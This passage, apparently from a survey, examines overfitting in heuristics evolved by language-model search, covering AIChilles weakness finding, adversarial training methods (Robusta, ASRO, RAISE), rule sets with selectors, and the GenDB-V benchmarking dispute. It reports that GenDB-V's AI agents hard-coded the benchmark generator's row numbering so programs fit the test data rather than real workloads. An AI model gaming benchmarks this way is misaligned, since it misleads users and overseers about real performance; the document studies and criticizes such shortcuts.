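The choice of baseline can matter more than the sample size. The earlier version of the benchmark paper, *CO-Bench* (2025), reported an average score of 0.842 for FunSearch, compared with 0.301 for OR-Tools and 0.316 for Gurobi. These two general-purpose solvers had only ten seconds per instance and often returned no valid solution. Human experts who spent up to 30 minutes on each problem scored 0.803. FunSearch therefore led the solvers by more than 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, but led the human experts by only 0.04.

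Researchers should also tune the baseline, using the search instances and a similar budget. Sun, Ye and colleagues gave a standard tuning program 50 attempts, the same number as the language model. On Zamkeller, a puzzle about reordering numbers, the evolved solver beat the established solver Kissat at its default settings but clearly lost to the tuned version. Switching off two preprocessing steps accounted for most of Kissat's improvement.

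Averages also need a breakdown by class. FunSearch beat the tuned classical solvers of Sun, Feng and colleagues on average score, 0.842 to 0.797, but it returned valid solutions to every test instance on only 18 of the 36 problems, compared with 22 for the classical solvers. A breakdown can also mislead, because a rule whose performance has not changed will appear to fail at least one of ten independent tests about 40% of the time at the 5% level. A surprising loss in one class is a reason to draw new instances of that class and test again.

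## Searching for failing inputs, and training against them

A program can search for inputs on which an evolved rule does badly, and can also feed them back into the search that produces the rule.

### The differential test

A differential test runs two programs on the same valid input and compares the results. AIChilles, from Zhou and colleagues, automates this test for a human-written program P and its evolved replacement P′. It checks for weaknesses in correctness (crashes and invalid results), running time, memory use and solution quality.

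The comparison needs no optimal solution, which would often take too long to compute. It also filters out inputs that are equally hard for both programs, but it misses any fault that P and P′ share.

### How AIChilles searches

AIChilles first works out which inputs are valid, because evaluators rarely list them. In Prism, for instance, no program can place a model that is larger than a GPU, so a crash on such a model doesn't show a flaw in the program. A parser collects the constants, default values and arguments in the evaluator's code that might describe a workload. A language-model agent then infers a range for each one and the constraints between them. When Zhou and colleagues had the agent do both steps, the number of parameters it found varied widely from run to run. AIChilles checks the inferred ranges by running sample workloads on P and returns any error message to the agent, which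 never had to revise the ranges more than once.

The agent is instructed to vary settings that the original program kept constant, such as the number of GPUs. An input is therefore valid if P can process it, even if no operator would run it.

In the second step, AIChilles searches with a separate agent for each kind of weakness. A single agent that found a crash tended to keep proposing variations of it. On both Prism and transaction ordering, the single agent found only one kind of weakness, while the separate agents found three. Each agent alters a promising workload and runs P′ on it. If P′ behaves in a new way, AIChilles also runs P and compares the two.

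AIChilles counts how often each line of P′ runs to decide whether a workload produces new behaviour. Comparing the workloads' settings would be a poor guide, because very different settings may exercise the code in the same way. Recording only which lines ran would be better, but it would not distinguish a loop that runs ten times from one that runs a million times, and many slowdowns consist of that difference. AIChilles groups workloads with similar counts and keeps the one in each group with the largest gap between the programs as a starting point for further changes.

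In the last step, AIChilles finds the function whose lines dominate each failing run. Failures of the same kind with the same dominant function count as one weakness. A language model writes an explanation of the cause, but it is not used to decide whether the weakness exists.

### Forty-nine weaknesses in 30 programs

Zhou and colleagues tested the highest-scoring programs from three search systems, each used with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on five applications. The systems were OpenEvolve, Engram and AdaEvolve, which shifts effort towards whatever is improving fastest. The applications included Cloudcast, which plans data transfers between clouds, and LLM-SQL, which reorders table rows and columns so that successive prompts to a language model begin with the same text.

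AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses in the 30 programs:

| Kind of weakness | Number |
|---|---|
| Running time | 25 |
| Memory | 11 |
| Correctness | 7 |
| Solution quality | 6 |

Only the last six involve worse solutions, the usual sign of overfitting. The 36 weaknesses in time and memory come largely from programs that do much more work than the ones they replaced. In transaction ordering, the human program builds one order and tries a fixed number of candidates for each position. A version from AdaEvolve with GPT-5 stores every partial order it has examined and resets its trial counter after each improvement. That one program has five of the running-time weaknesses and four of the memory weaknesses. Some of these probably have the same cause, because a function that wastes both time and memory counts twice.

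In an expert-balancing program that AdaEvolve evolved with Claude Opus 4.6, a single shortcut can cause both poor solutions and crashes. The task is to make extra copies of busy experts to divide their load. The human program adds one copy at a time, always for the expert with the highest load per copy. The evolved program ranks the experts once and then adds up to 20 copies from that ranking.

Suppose three experts have loads of 12, 5 and 4, and there is room for three more copies. The human-written program gives two extra copies to the first expert and one to the second, for loads per copy of 4, 2.5 and 4. The evolved program gives each expert one extra copy, for loads per copy of 6, 2.5 and 2, so its busiest copy carries 50% more load than the human-written program's. With 8 experts and room for 288 copies in total, the evolved program crashes because it tries to read 20 entries from a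 ranking that has only 8.

The weaknesses also depended on the search system. AdaEvolve's programs had all four kinds, while Engram's stayed closer to the original code and had only two.

### Comparison with fuzzing

Fuzzing is a standard way to find software faults by running a program on many random or slightly altered inputs. Zhou and colleagues compared AIChilles with three fuzzing methods and a single language-model agent. Each method ran five times with a six-hour limit, and all received the workload settings that AIChilles had inferred.

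The methods differed least on crashes. In transaction ordering, AIChilles found up to 12 distinct weaknesses in running time, while no other method found more than three in any application. The other methods found no weaknesses in solution quality. These weaknesses often appear only under a particular combination of settings, and changing one setting at a time may give no sign of them.

On Prism, AIChilles used 2.4 hours of processor time and $8.95 of language-model calls. The single agent used 1.2 hours and $10.24, and the fuzzers used between 5.8 and 6.7 hours with no model cost. The comparison somewhat favours AIChilles, because the line counts that guide its search also determine which failures count as distinct. This bias cannot explain the result for solution quality, where the other methods found no failures.

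### How common are the failures?

A failing input shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. Sometimes an operator can work that out from the code. The crash in the expert-balancing program happens only with fewer than 20 experts, so an operator whose model has 20 or more can disregard it. If a failure depends on changing demand, the operator can count how many recorded workloads meet the conditions that cause it.

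If none of n independent workloads triggers a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below about 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 1,000 workloads, this bound is about 0.3%. The bound does not apply if someone can choose the inputs. An attacker who knows which workload slows down a scheduler can send it repeatedly, so Zhou and colleagues treat hidden slowdowns as a security risk.

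The frequency of each kind of list also determines which rule is better. Suppose rule A has 2% excess bins on ordinary lists and 40% on a rare kind, while rule B has 4% on both. A has the lower average when the rare kind makes up less than 2/38, or 5.3%, of all lists. A search that minimizes the worst case would choose B even if the rare kind never occurred.

### Penalizing weaknesses during the search

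Zhou and colleagues also tried to prevent weaknesses, using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. They first added to the prompt a warning about all four kinds of weakness. In a second version, AIChilles tested every new program for 100 rounds. If it found any weakness, the program's score became −100, and the language model received the failing workload as feedback.

| Application | Human program | AdaEvolve | With warning | With penalty |
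|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 |
| Expert balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 |
| Prism | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 |
| LLM-SQL | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| Transaction ordering | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 |

Even with the warning, the winning program for every application had at least one weakness. With the penalty, AIChilles found no weaknesses in any of the winners, but much of the gain over the human programs disappeared. Prism lost all of its gain, transaction ordering kept about 8%, and LLM-SQL kept about half. Cloudcast had no gain before the penalty. Expert balancing was an exception, as its gain rose from 12% to 21%.

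The lost gains may not all be due to overfitting, because the penalty also rules out programs that find better solutions but take too long on a single workload, even if an operator would accept the delay. A run that penalized only losses in solution quality would separate the two effects.

The winners' clean results are also weaker than they look, because AIChilles, the tool used to check the winners, had already guided the search. A different tool, or a longer AIChilles run, might still find weaknesses.

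### Robusta: a separate rule for each hard region

*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) describes Robusta, a system that directs the search at inputs where an existing rule does badly. The case study is a Microsoft rule for routing network traffic, which sends every small demand along its shortest path and then routes the large ones optimally.

A constructed example shows the weakness. The links from node 1 to node 2 and from node 2 to node 3 can each carry 10 units, and a detour from 1 to 3 can carry 5. There is a small demand of 5 units from 1 to 3, and large demands of 10 units each from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The rule sends the small demand through node 2, which leaves room for only 5 units of each large demand, so the network carries 15 units. If the small demand took the detour, the network could carry all 25.

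Robusta finds such cases with a heuristic analyzer, a program that takes mathematical models of a rule and of the optimal solution and calculates where they differ most. The method has four steps:

1. The analyzer identifies regions of the input space where the original rule does badly, and the decisions that differ from the optimum there.
2. A language model describes what the bad inputs in each region have in common, and a second call turns this into suggestions for improving the rule.
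3. A search like FunSearch evolves a separate rule for each region. It keeps a candidate that reduces the largest loss on that region's inputs, or one that equals the best so far but works differently.
4. When the system is in use, the region of each new input determines which rule runs.

Karimi and colleagues tested Robusta with five regions on a network of 20 nodes and 30 links, using 1,500 held-out inputs. Robusta's largest loss was 0.5% of the original rule's, compared with 14% for FunSearch. The claim of 28 times better worst-case performance comes from this comparison. The average loss was 0.01% of the original's for Robusta and 2.07% for FunSearch. All rules had a 120-second limit and nearly the same running times.

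These figures measure how well the new rules fix the original rule's failures. The analyzer needs a mathematical model of the rule it examines, and language models could not produce one for the evolved code. Karimi and colleagues therefore found hard inputs only for the original rule and used them throughout. The new rules may perform badly on other inputs. The held-out inputs also appear to come from the hard regions. If so, even the average is weak evidence of how the rules perform on ordinary traffic.

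Less than half of the improvement carried over to a test network with 196 nodes. The largest loss there was 46% for the original rule and 27% for the rule evolved on the small network. This means 59% of the original loss remained, compared with 0.5% on the network used in the search.

Using several rules limits the loss in average performance. In one region, a few large demands compete with many small ones for the same links, and the rule for that region routes the largest demands first. That rule is slower, and Karimi and colleagues warn that it may do badly elsewhere, but this is acceptable if other rules handle the other traffic. An operator can also run several rules in parallel, including the original, and use the best result. Online bin packing does not allow this, because no rule can undo a placement.

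### ASRO: rules against instance generators

Robusta's hard inputs stay the same while the rules improve. In ASRO (Algorithm Space Response Oracles), Ke and colleagues evolve the inputs as well. One search produces rules, called solvers, and another produces generators, which are programs that create problem instances. Solvers score higher the smaller their gap to a reference solution, and generators score higher for widening that gap.

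The two lists from the introduction to online bin packing show how a round works. Suppose the solvers so far are First Fit and Best Fit, and there are two generators, one that always produces the first list and one that always produces the second. The table gives the excess bins.

| Solver | Generator 1: 5, 6, 3, 4, 2 | Generator 2: 5, 7, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First Fit | 0% | 50% |
| Best Fit | 50% | 0% |

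If all the lists came from generator 1, First Fit would be perfect. The most damaging mixture uses each generator half the time, so both rules average 25%. ASRO calculates this mixture and searches for a new solver that does well against it. It also calculates the best mixture of solvers, again half and half, and searches for a new generator that does well against that mixture. It then adds both new programs to the existing ones and starts the next round. Because the old generators stay available, a new solver can still be penalized for doing badly on lists that earlier solvers handled well.

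Ke and colleagues ran eight rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2. They used the same search procedure as the baseline, Evolution of Heuristics, which trained on a fixed source. For packing, that source was a Weibull distribution, and ASRO also always gave it at least 30% of the weight. The table shows the percentage gap on test lists. The first three columns are public benchmarks, two of which contain the same items in different orders.

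| Rule | Falkenauer T | Hard28, random order | Hard28, smallest first | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Fit | 12.63 | 9.88 | 40.02 | 2.02 |
| Best Fit | 12.66 | 8.45 | 40.02 | 1.75 |
| Evolution of Heuristics | 12.11 | 8.40 | 40.02 | 1.56 |
| ASRO | 7.11 | 8.06 | 12.45 | 1.20 |

On the Weibull lists, ASRO's gap was smaller than the baseline's. Its largest gain came on lists that start with the smallest items. Best Fit packs the small items together, leaving none to pair with the large items that arrive later. One generator that Ke and colleagues print as a typical example sorts its items and then shuffles them only within short blocks. The test set with the largest gain therefore resembles the training lists in how its items are ordered. On the same items in random order, the gain was only 0.34 points.

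For the travelling salesman problem, Ke and colleagues also tested simpler ways of varying the training instances. One used a fixed mixture of five layouts, including clusters, grids and rings. Another, called self-play, had solvers and generators compete but kept only the latest of each. The table gives the gap to the optimum on TSPLIB, a public collection of routing problems, and on randomly placed cities.

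| Training instances | Up to 200 cities | 201–500 | 501–1,000 | Over 1,000 | Random, 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layout only | 0.77 | 1.99 | 3.40 | 4.20 | 0.27 |
| Fixed mixture | 0.44 | 1.17 | 2.03 | 3.66 | 0.28 |
| Self-play | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.22 | 3.50 | 0.22 |
| ASRO | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.73 | 2.82 | 0.06 |

On the TSPLIB problems, the fixed mixture alone achieved 39% to 82% of ASRO's improvement. Much of the benefit therefore comes from variety, which a user can provide without an adversary. ASRO still did better in every column.

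The main drawback is computing time, because every solver has to run against every generator. When both methods had 2,200 seconds, ASRO's gap on problems with more than 1,000 cities was 3.99%, barely better than the baseline's 4.20%. On problems with up to 200 cities, its gap was still less than half the baseline's.

On delivery routing, ASRO beat the baseline on all seven benchmark families. On the X family, for example, its gap was 13.65%, compared with 25.71% for the baseline. But the comparison did not include the Clarke–Wright rule, which beat the evolved solvers in Cozzuto's tests.

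### RAISE: the worst lists within a set distance

An unrestricted adversary may produce inputs that would never occur in practice. In *RAISE*, Liu and colleagues therefore allow only instances close to the training set. For training instances S and a radius ε, they look for the rule h that solves

max over h of [ min over s′ of score(h, s′) ], where s′ is within ε of some instance in S

The distance between two instances is the mean absolute difference between their feature vectors. If the vectors list the share of items at each of 200 possible sizes, a radius of 0.002 allows a total difference of 0.4, so up to 20% of the items can move to other sizes. A radius of 0.01 would exclude nothing, because it allows a total difference of 2, the largest possible between two distributions.

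The packing search starts with five Weibull lists and evolves rules with a language model. Every five generations, it pauses to look for a list on which the current best rule does badly. This inner search describes a distribution of item sizes by 18 numbers, which combine nine basic shapes and can change the list's length by up to 10%. If a distribution b′ is too far from the nearest training list b, the search moves it back to the boundary:

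b + (ε / distance) × (b′ − b)

RAISE adds the worst list it finds to the scored instances and rescores all current rules. The inner search uses no language model and adds less than 20% to the computing time. Although the formula uses the worst score, the program averages over the scored lists because a single extreme list would otherwise dominate the selection. In practice, RAISE therefore optimizes an average over a set that gains harder lists as the search proceeds.

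The table gives the percentage of excess bins on the same five test distributions as in the earlier comparison, for lists of 5,000 items and a capacity of 200.

| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 1.72 | 2.80 | 1.91 | 0.30 | 3.01 | 1.95 |
| EoH-S | 2.32 | 3.01 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 3.81 | 4.23 | 0.82 | 3.44 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
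| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.95 | 2.91 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.92 | 1.67 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 2.79 | 3.40 | 1.01 | 0.27 | 2.64 | 2.02 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 1.67 | 2.76 | 2.06 | 0.35 | 2.80 | 1.93 |

The best version of RAISE beat Best Fit on average, but the new Evolution of Heuristics rule did not. Across all 12 combinations of list length and capacity, RAISE averaged 1.95% and Best Fit averaged 2.10% (lower is better). RAISE did better than Best Fit at every capacity with 5,000 or 10,000 items, but worse at three of the four capacities with 1,000 items.

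In the lognormal column, robustness came with worse results. The smallest radius gave 0.82% and the next one 1.25%, while a rule from ReEvo, another search method that trains on a fixed set, reached 0.71%. At the largest radius, the results are close to Best Fit's on every distribution, so the search seems to have lost most of its specialization.

The role of the radius is hard to judge. The published radius of 0.002 is the one that did best on the test distributions, so selection may have inflated its lead. The paper also describes two versions without the distance limit in almost the same words, but one averaged 2.01% and the other 5.96%, compared with 1.95% for the full method. The first result suggests that the limit hardly matters, but the second suggests that it is essential. Removing the search for hard lists gave 3.60%, which is clearer evidence that those lists help.

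Such training was much less necessary in job scheduling and delivery routing. In job scheduling with ten machines, schedules averaged 1.227 times the lower bound with RAISE, 1.228 times with Evolution of Heuristics, and 1.356 times with the best classic rule. A rule evolved on one distribution therefore kept nearly all its advantage here, unlike in packing.

### A wider set of inputs, but still a limited one

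Training against hard inputs exposes a rule to a wider range of inputs, and the packing and routing results show gains on public benchmarks that neither side of the search had used. But an adversary can only train a rule on inputs it can produce. Three of RAISE's nine basic shapes (uniform, Gaussian and triangular) correspond to three of its five test distributions, so the test differs less from training than it seems to.

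Varied training lists alone also account for a large part of the benefit in packing. EoH-S, an extension of Evolution of Heuristics, came within 0.16 points of RAISE's best average. According to the paper's main text, EoH-S trained on 128 varied lists with no adversary, although the appendix gives the same five Weibull lists for every method.

A search can also overfit to the adversary it trains against. Ke and colleagues found that giving the original source very low weight could make results unstable on structured problems, which they attribute to overfitting to the evolved generators. They also measured how much a newly evolved generator could still worsen the current solvers' performance and how much a new solver could gain. The combined measure generally fell over the rounds. But the new generators came from the same language model and the same search, so they might have missed the same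 weaknesses.

A stricter test would run a new adversary that generates instances differently against the final rule, after the search has ended. A user could also keep one family of distributions out of training and use it only in the final test. If the rule beats the baseline on that family too, the gain is less likely to depend on the particular inputs the original adversary could produce.

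## When fitting one workload is the purpose

Training against hard inputs helps a rule work on more kinds of input, but it can shrink the rule's lead on the inputs it handled best, as happened to RAISE on lognormal lists. A user whose instances all come from one known source gains little from this trade. For this user, the target T is the same as the source D, so distribution shift adds nothing to the generalization gap, and worse results on other people's instances don't matter.

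### Why specialize

No rule is best on all instances. First Fit and Best Fit, for example, each do better than the other on one of the two lists from the introduction. More generally, the No Free Lunch theorem shows that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all conceivable problems with equal weight. On its own, the theorem is weak support for specialized rules, because nobody faces all conceivable problems equally often, and a general rule could still be the best on every problem that occurs in practice.

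In *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested single evolved packing rules on 94,500 varied lists of items. A rule from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) averaged 10.93% excess bins, compared with 10.94% for Best Fit. The evolved rules worked much like Best Fit. The searches were short, at 800 model queries each, but the results suggest that a single rule for such a broad mix has little room to improve.

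Many users don't face such a mix. A cache may serve the same application for years. Dwivedula and colleagues evolved caching rules on single traces, and these rules matched or beat every existing rule on those traces. Specializing rules in this way predates language models. In the 2000s, Edmund Burke and colleagues evolved packing rules with genetic programming, which assembles formulas from given parts. They accepted narrower rules in exchange for better performance on the intended class of problems.

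Search also takes fewer resources than it used to. One FunSearch experiment used 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, according to an estimate that Sim and colleagues cite. Each search in *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,000 candidate rules in about three hours on an ordinary desktop processor, with the language model running on a remote server.

### A set of rules and a selector

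A user with several kinds of instances can keep a specialist for each kind. EoH-S evolves such a set H directly. It minimizes

F(H) = [best(H, 1) + … + best(H, m)] / m

where best(H, i) is the lowest excess that any rule in H achieves on instance i. In each round, the system writes ten new rules. It creates some by showing the language model the two existing rules whose results differ most across the instances, and others by editing a single good rule. It then picks ten of the 20 old and new rules for the next round. The first pick is the rule with the best average, and each later pick is the rule that lowers F the most.

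A constructed example shows how this differs from keeping the rules with the best averages. The table gives excess bins in percent.

| Rule | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A2, a variant of A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |

A and A2 have the two best averages, and together they give F = 2.75. EoH-S would pick A and then B, which gives F = 2, and adding C would lower F to 1. B and C alone would also give F = 1, so picking rules one at a time does not always give the best small set.

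F assumes that someone always chooses the right rule. A selector with only B and C gets 1% when it is right and 6% when it is wrong, so it must be right more than 60% of the time to beat rule A alone.

Liu and colleagues evolved sets of rules on 128 Weibull lists of 200 to 2,000 items, then tested them on longer lists and larger bins. The table gives the average percentage of excess bins, using the best rule in each set for each list.

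| Rules | 1,000 items, capacity 200 | 5,000 items, capacity 200 | 10,000 items, capacity 200 | 10,000 items, capacity 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 2.20 | 1.61 | 1.54 | 0.50 |
| EoH, one rule | 2.40 | 1.82 | 1.70 | 0.59 |
| EoH, ten best rules | 2.16 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 0.51 |
| EoH-S, ten rules | 1.13 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The single EoH rule, evolved on the same varied lists, did slightly worse than Best Fit. Adding its nine runners-up hardly helped, probably because they were too similar. The EoH-S set did much better, but users may not achieve these figures, because online packing does not allow running all ten rules and keeping the best result.

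InstSpecHH, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, includes a selector. It describes a packing task by the number of items, the bin capacity, the average item size relative to capacity, the shape of the size distribution and the order in which items arrive. The combinations give 4,500 subclasses, of which 3,150 serve for training. The method has three steps:

1. For each training subclass, an EoH search evolves a rule on 30 lists, with 800 model queries.
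2. The system runs the rules from the 20 most similar subclasses on the same lists and keeps whichever rule does best.
3. For a new list, it finds the few subclasses with the closest features. A language model or a small neural network then chooses one of their rules.

The paper applies the same procedure to delivery routing, with 675 subclasses according to its body and 365 according to its abstract. The table shows percentage gaps, measured against a lower bound for packing and against a strong solver's routes for routing. All test instances come from subclasses that the searches had not used.

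| Method | Packing | Routing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human-written rule | 10.85 | 18.92 |
| EoH, one rule | 10.84 | 5.36 |
| InstSpecHH without step 2, language model chooses | 7.03 | 8.89 |
| InstSpecHH, random choice among the closest | 4.95 | 4.69 |
| InstSpecHH, always the closest | 4.88 | 4.40 |
| InstSpecHH, language model chooses | 4.78 | 4.38 |
| InstSpecHH, neural network chooses | 4.62 | 4.39 |

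Choosing badly among the closest subclasses worsens results only slightly, by at most 0.33 points in packing, but choosing from the wrong part of the feature space could worsen them far more, as c14's results on unfamiliar lists show. The selector also needs the features before the first item arrives. A warehouse that packs similar orders every day may know them, but other users may not.

InstSpecHH used a smaller language model than EoH, which put it at a disadvantage in the comparison with a single rule, but it also used far more queries. Its 3,150 packing searches made about 2.5 million queries, against 800 for the single rule. At roughly 2.8 hours each, those searches would take about a year if run one after another. Splitting the problem was also not enough by itself, since without step 2 the routing specialists did worse than one general rule.

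Part of the gain in packing may come from the order in which items arrive. In about a third of the subclasses they arrive smallest first, an order in which Best Fit did very badly in Ke and colleagues' tests. A user could perhaps get much of the benefit from two or three rules and a check of the arrival order.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that their set takes less time than evolving a separate rule for each list when there are more than 3,152 lists. Building the set takes almost exactly that many searches, so the figure doesn't help a user choose between the set and Best Fit.

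### A fast method that checks its assumptions

A specialized heuristic can also check its assumptions as it runs and switch to a general method when a check fails. For example, a program could use c12 only while the bin capacity is 150 and every item so far measures between 20 and 100, and otherwise use Best Fit. These checks would catch a change of units but not a list of items between 65 and 71, which meets both conditions and still makes c12 use twice as many bins as necessary. It is hard to list every condition under which a heuristic packs well.

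Databases suit this design better, because a program can often check the exact fact its shortcut depends on. Lao and Trummer (2026), in *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V*, had AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 write a separate program for each query template, which is a database query with blanks for values such as a date. Before the agents start, a fixed translator turns the template into a mathematical statement of the permitted results. The agents look for a fast design, then write a proof for it. An independent verifier accepts the program only if the proof covers every database that satisfies the declared rules and every permitted value in the blanks, so the proof has to cover the fallback as well as the fast method.

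The tests used two benchmarks. TPC-H has 22 templates and artificial data from a public program called dbgen, while SEC-EDGAR has six templates and data from companies' financial statements. When the agents could also design how the data is stored, their programs ran on average 22.0 times as fast as Umbra and 51.6 times as fast as DuckDB, both general-purpose database engines, on TPC-H. On SEC-EDGAR, the factors were 28.3 and 61.3. With the data in plain columns, the average speedups were between 1.84 and 5.49.

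Lao and Trummer also examined programs from Bespoke OLAP, a similar system that relies on tests instead of proofs. They found wrong answers for 16 of the 28 templates. One program assumed that no order has more than 64 lines and failed on an order with 70. Most of the failures appeared only on specially built databases, but one occurred on the original SEC-EDGAR data, where an unseen currency value made the program return 21 rows instead of 22. Overfitting can therefore cause wrong answers when a program's assumptions are not checked. GenDB-V's proofs rule out such errors as long as the specification and the verifier are correct.

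### The dispute over GenDB-V

Thomas Neumann, the researcher behind Umbra, objected in *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), a post on the blog Database Architects. He started with how fast the hardware can read the data. On a smaller version of TPC-H, the 22 queries read about 15 GB of compressed data. His machine can move 54 GB per second, so reading the data takes about 280 milliseconds. Umbra answers all 22 queries in about 540 milliseconds, so an engine that reads all the data on that machine cannot be even twice as fast as Umbra.

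GenDB-V's programs therefore have to avoid reading most of the data, and Neumann showed how they do it. One template, Q2, returns suppliers in order of account balance. The agents stored a list of suppliers in that order, so the program can stop as soon as it has found enough matches. The program takes 0.73 milliseconds, compared with 165 milliseconds for the version with plain columns. Neumann calls such structures precomputation.

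Lao and Trummer prohibited stored answers, precomputed totals and extra copies of the data, but they allowed sorting and indexes on single tables. A company that runs Q2 all day would probably want such an index. But the comparison is weak because Umbra and DuckDB ran with their default storage designs. A test against the same engines with indexes chosen for these queries would show how much the generated code itself contributes.

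Neumann's second discovery was more serious. In the program for Q18 with plain columns, the agents had hard-coded how dbgen numbers its rows. Customer k is in row k − 1, counting rows from zero. Order numbers come in blocks of 32, of which dbgen uses only eight, so the program expects order k in row

8 · ⌊k/32⌋ + (k mod 32) − 1

Order 34, for example, should be in row 8 + 2 − 1 = 9. The program checks that row first. If the order isn't there, it searches the table row by row, but this never happens on dbgen's data.

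If someone deletes the first order, all later orders move up one row and every later guess is wrong. Lookups still return the correct answer, but in a table with a million rows, each takes about 500,000 steps on average instead of one. Neumann did not time this case, and the query's slowdown would depend on how many orders it looks up.

Lao and Trummer tested for overfitting by running the programs with query parameter values that the agents had not seen. On TPC-H with 64 threads, the average time was 16.27 milliseconds for unseen values and 17.02 for the ones used in the search. But the data still came from dbgen, so this test could not reveal the shortcut. *Fair Benchmarking Considered Difficult* (Raasveldt, Holanda and colleagues, 2018) described a similar shortcut in a prototype from a leading conference paper, which had hard-coded facts about another TPC-H query.

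Jiale Lao, first author of the GenDB-V paper, replied under the post that Neumann's observations were correct. He agreed that guessing dbgen's row numbers fits the program to the generator rather than to a customer, and said he would stop the agents from doing it. But he defended specialization itself, arguing that a program may rely on a property that its own storage creates, or that the customer declares and the system checks. For instance, if a customer declares that a column never contains negative numbers, a program that counts values above −5 can return the number of rows without reading the column.

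Lao counts the program for Q21 as fair specialization only in the version that uses storage designed by the agents. The program is fast when all lines of an order are next to each other. The agents' storage groups the lines this way whatever sequence they arrive in. With plain columns, the grouping depends on the sequence in which the rows arrive, and the program checks for it and has a fallback.

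Neumann answered that the paper's title presents GenDB-V as a replacement for existing engines, but that users will always need a general engine to fall back on. Lao had already suggested Umbra or DuckDB as the fallback. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent called Foma, quotes some of the later comments and reports that Lao promised to change the title and limited his claim to beating an "untuned general-purpose engine, on a specific target".

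The two researchers therefore agree on most of the facts. The plain-column results on TPC-H overstate what a customer could expect, though the published averages don't show by how much. Not all of the gain can come from dbgen, because the plain-column programs also beat DuckDB in all 18 combinations of query and thread count on SEC-EDGAR, and Umbra in 15.

They still differ on what a benchmark should measure. Foma reports that Neumann wants workloads the builder doesn't know in advance and data that changes over time. Lao plans to freeze an engine, have a separate agent write new workloads, and report how the engine performs on them. Both proposals suit a general engine better than a specialist, which is supposed to know its queries. The organization behind TPC-H faced the same problem in 1999, when stored totals had cut some TPC-D query times to almost nothing. It split TPC-D into TPC-R,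 for known queries, and TPC-H, for unplanned ones. A fair test of a specialist would keep the customer's queries, run them on later data with rows inserted and deleted, and report how often the checks fail.

### When c14 pays

Whether a specialist without a selector or a fallback pays depends on how often it meets unfamiliar instances. Suppose it uses a share g fewer bins than Best Fit on its own distribution and a share L more on other instances, and that a share q of the work comes from elsewhere. It saves bins overall if

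(1 − q) · g > q · L, or q < g / (g + L)

On Weibull lists of 5,000 items, Sim and colleagues measured an excess of 0.69% for c14 and 4.14% for Best Fit, so g = 1 − 1.0069/1.0414, or 3.3%. Across their 12 datasets, the average excess was 113.21% for c14 and 5.85% for Best Fit, so L = 2.1321/1.0585 − 1, or about 101%. The limit for q is g/(g + L), or 3.2%.

| Share of work from elsewhere | Net change in bins compared with Best Fit |
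|---|---|
| 0% | −3.3% |
| 1% | −2.3% |
| 2% | −1.2% |
| 3% | −0.2% |
| 5% | +1.9% |

This calculation assumes that every bin costs the same and that the unfamiliar instances resemble the 12 datasets. It measures q by the number of bins Best Fit would use, not by the number of lists. The limit is sensitive to both g and L. On lists of 1,000 items, c14 saves only 0.9%, which lowers the limit to 0.9%. If c14 used only 5% more bins than Best Fit on the unfamiliar instances, the limit would be 40%. Most of the 12 datasets have very large capacities, so a user who converts all sizes to a capacity of 100 might lose much less.

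### The cost of search and of noticing a shift

The savings also have to cover the cost of the search. On a list of 5,000 items, c14 saves about 69 bins. A FunSearch experiment costs $800 to $1,400, so it would recover its cost after 12 to 21 lists if a bin costs one dollar, and after about 1,200 to 2,000 lists if a bin costs one cent. Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold rule takes minutes to tune on a laptop, so it would recover its cost almost immediately.

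GenDB-V's 22 TPC-H programs, with their own storage, cost $1,868 to produce. At best, they run all 22 queries in 0.75 seconds, compared with 10.2 seconds for Umbra. If a server costs three dollars an hour, each run saves about 0.8 cents, so the search pays for itself after about 237,000 runs, or five and a half months at one run a minute. This counts only machine time, and faster answers may be worth more to the user than the savings on the server.

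A change in the workload can quickly cancel the savings. With L at 101% and g at 3.3%, one list packed after the change cancels the gain from about 31 earlier lists of the same size. A user who packs one list a day and checks the results once a week could lose seven months of savings before noticing.

With c14, however, a failure this large is easy to spot, because the user can track the percentage of excess bins while the list is still arriving. After 500 items from its own distribution, c14 should have used about 200 bins plus some 14 extra, an excess of about 7%. If the excess is above 20% at that point, the program can switch to Best Fit for the remaining 4,500 items. If the loss builds up evenly, switching reduces L from 101% to about 10% and raises the break-even share from 3.2% to about 25%. A false alarm does little harm, since the result is then roughly the same as Best Fit's.

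Small losses take longer to detect. The user can simulate Best Fit on the same items and compare bin counts, but detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes about 157 lists under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size table. If each list needs 2,000 bins, the loss by then would be about 314 bins, which is what c14 saves on five lists from its own distribution.
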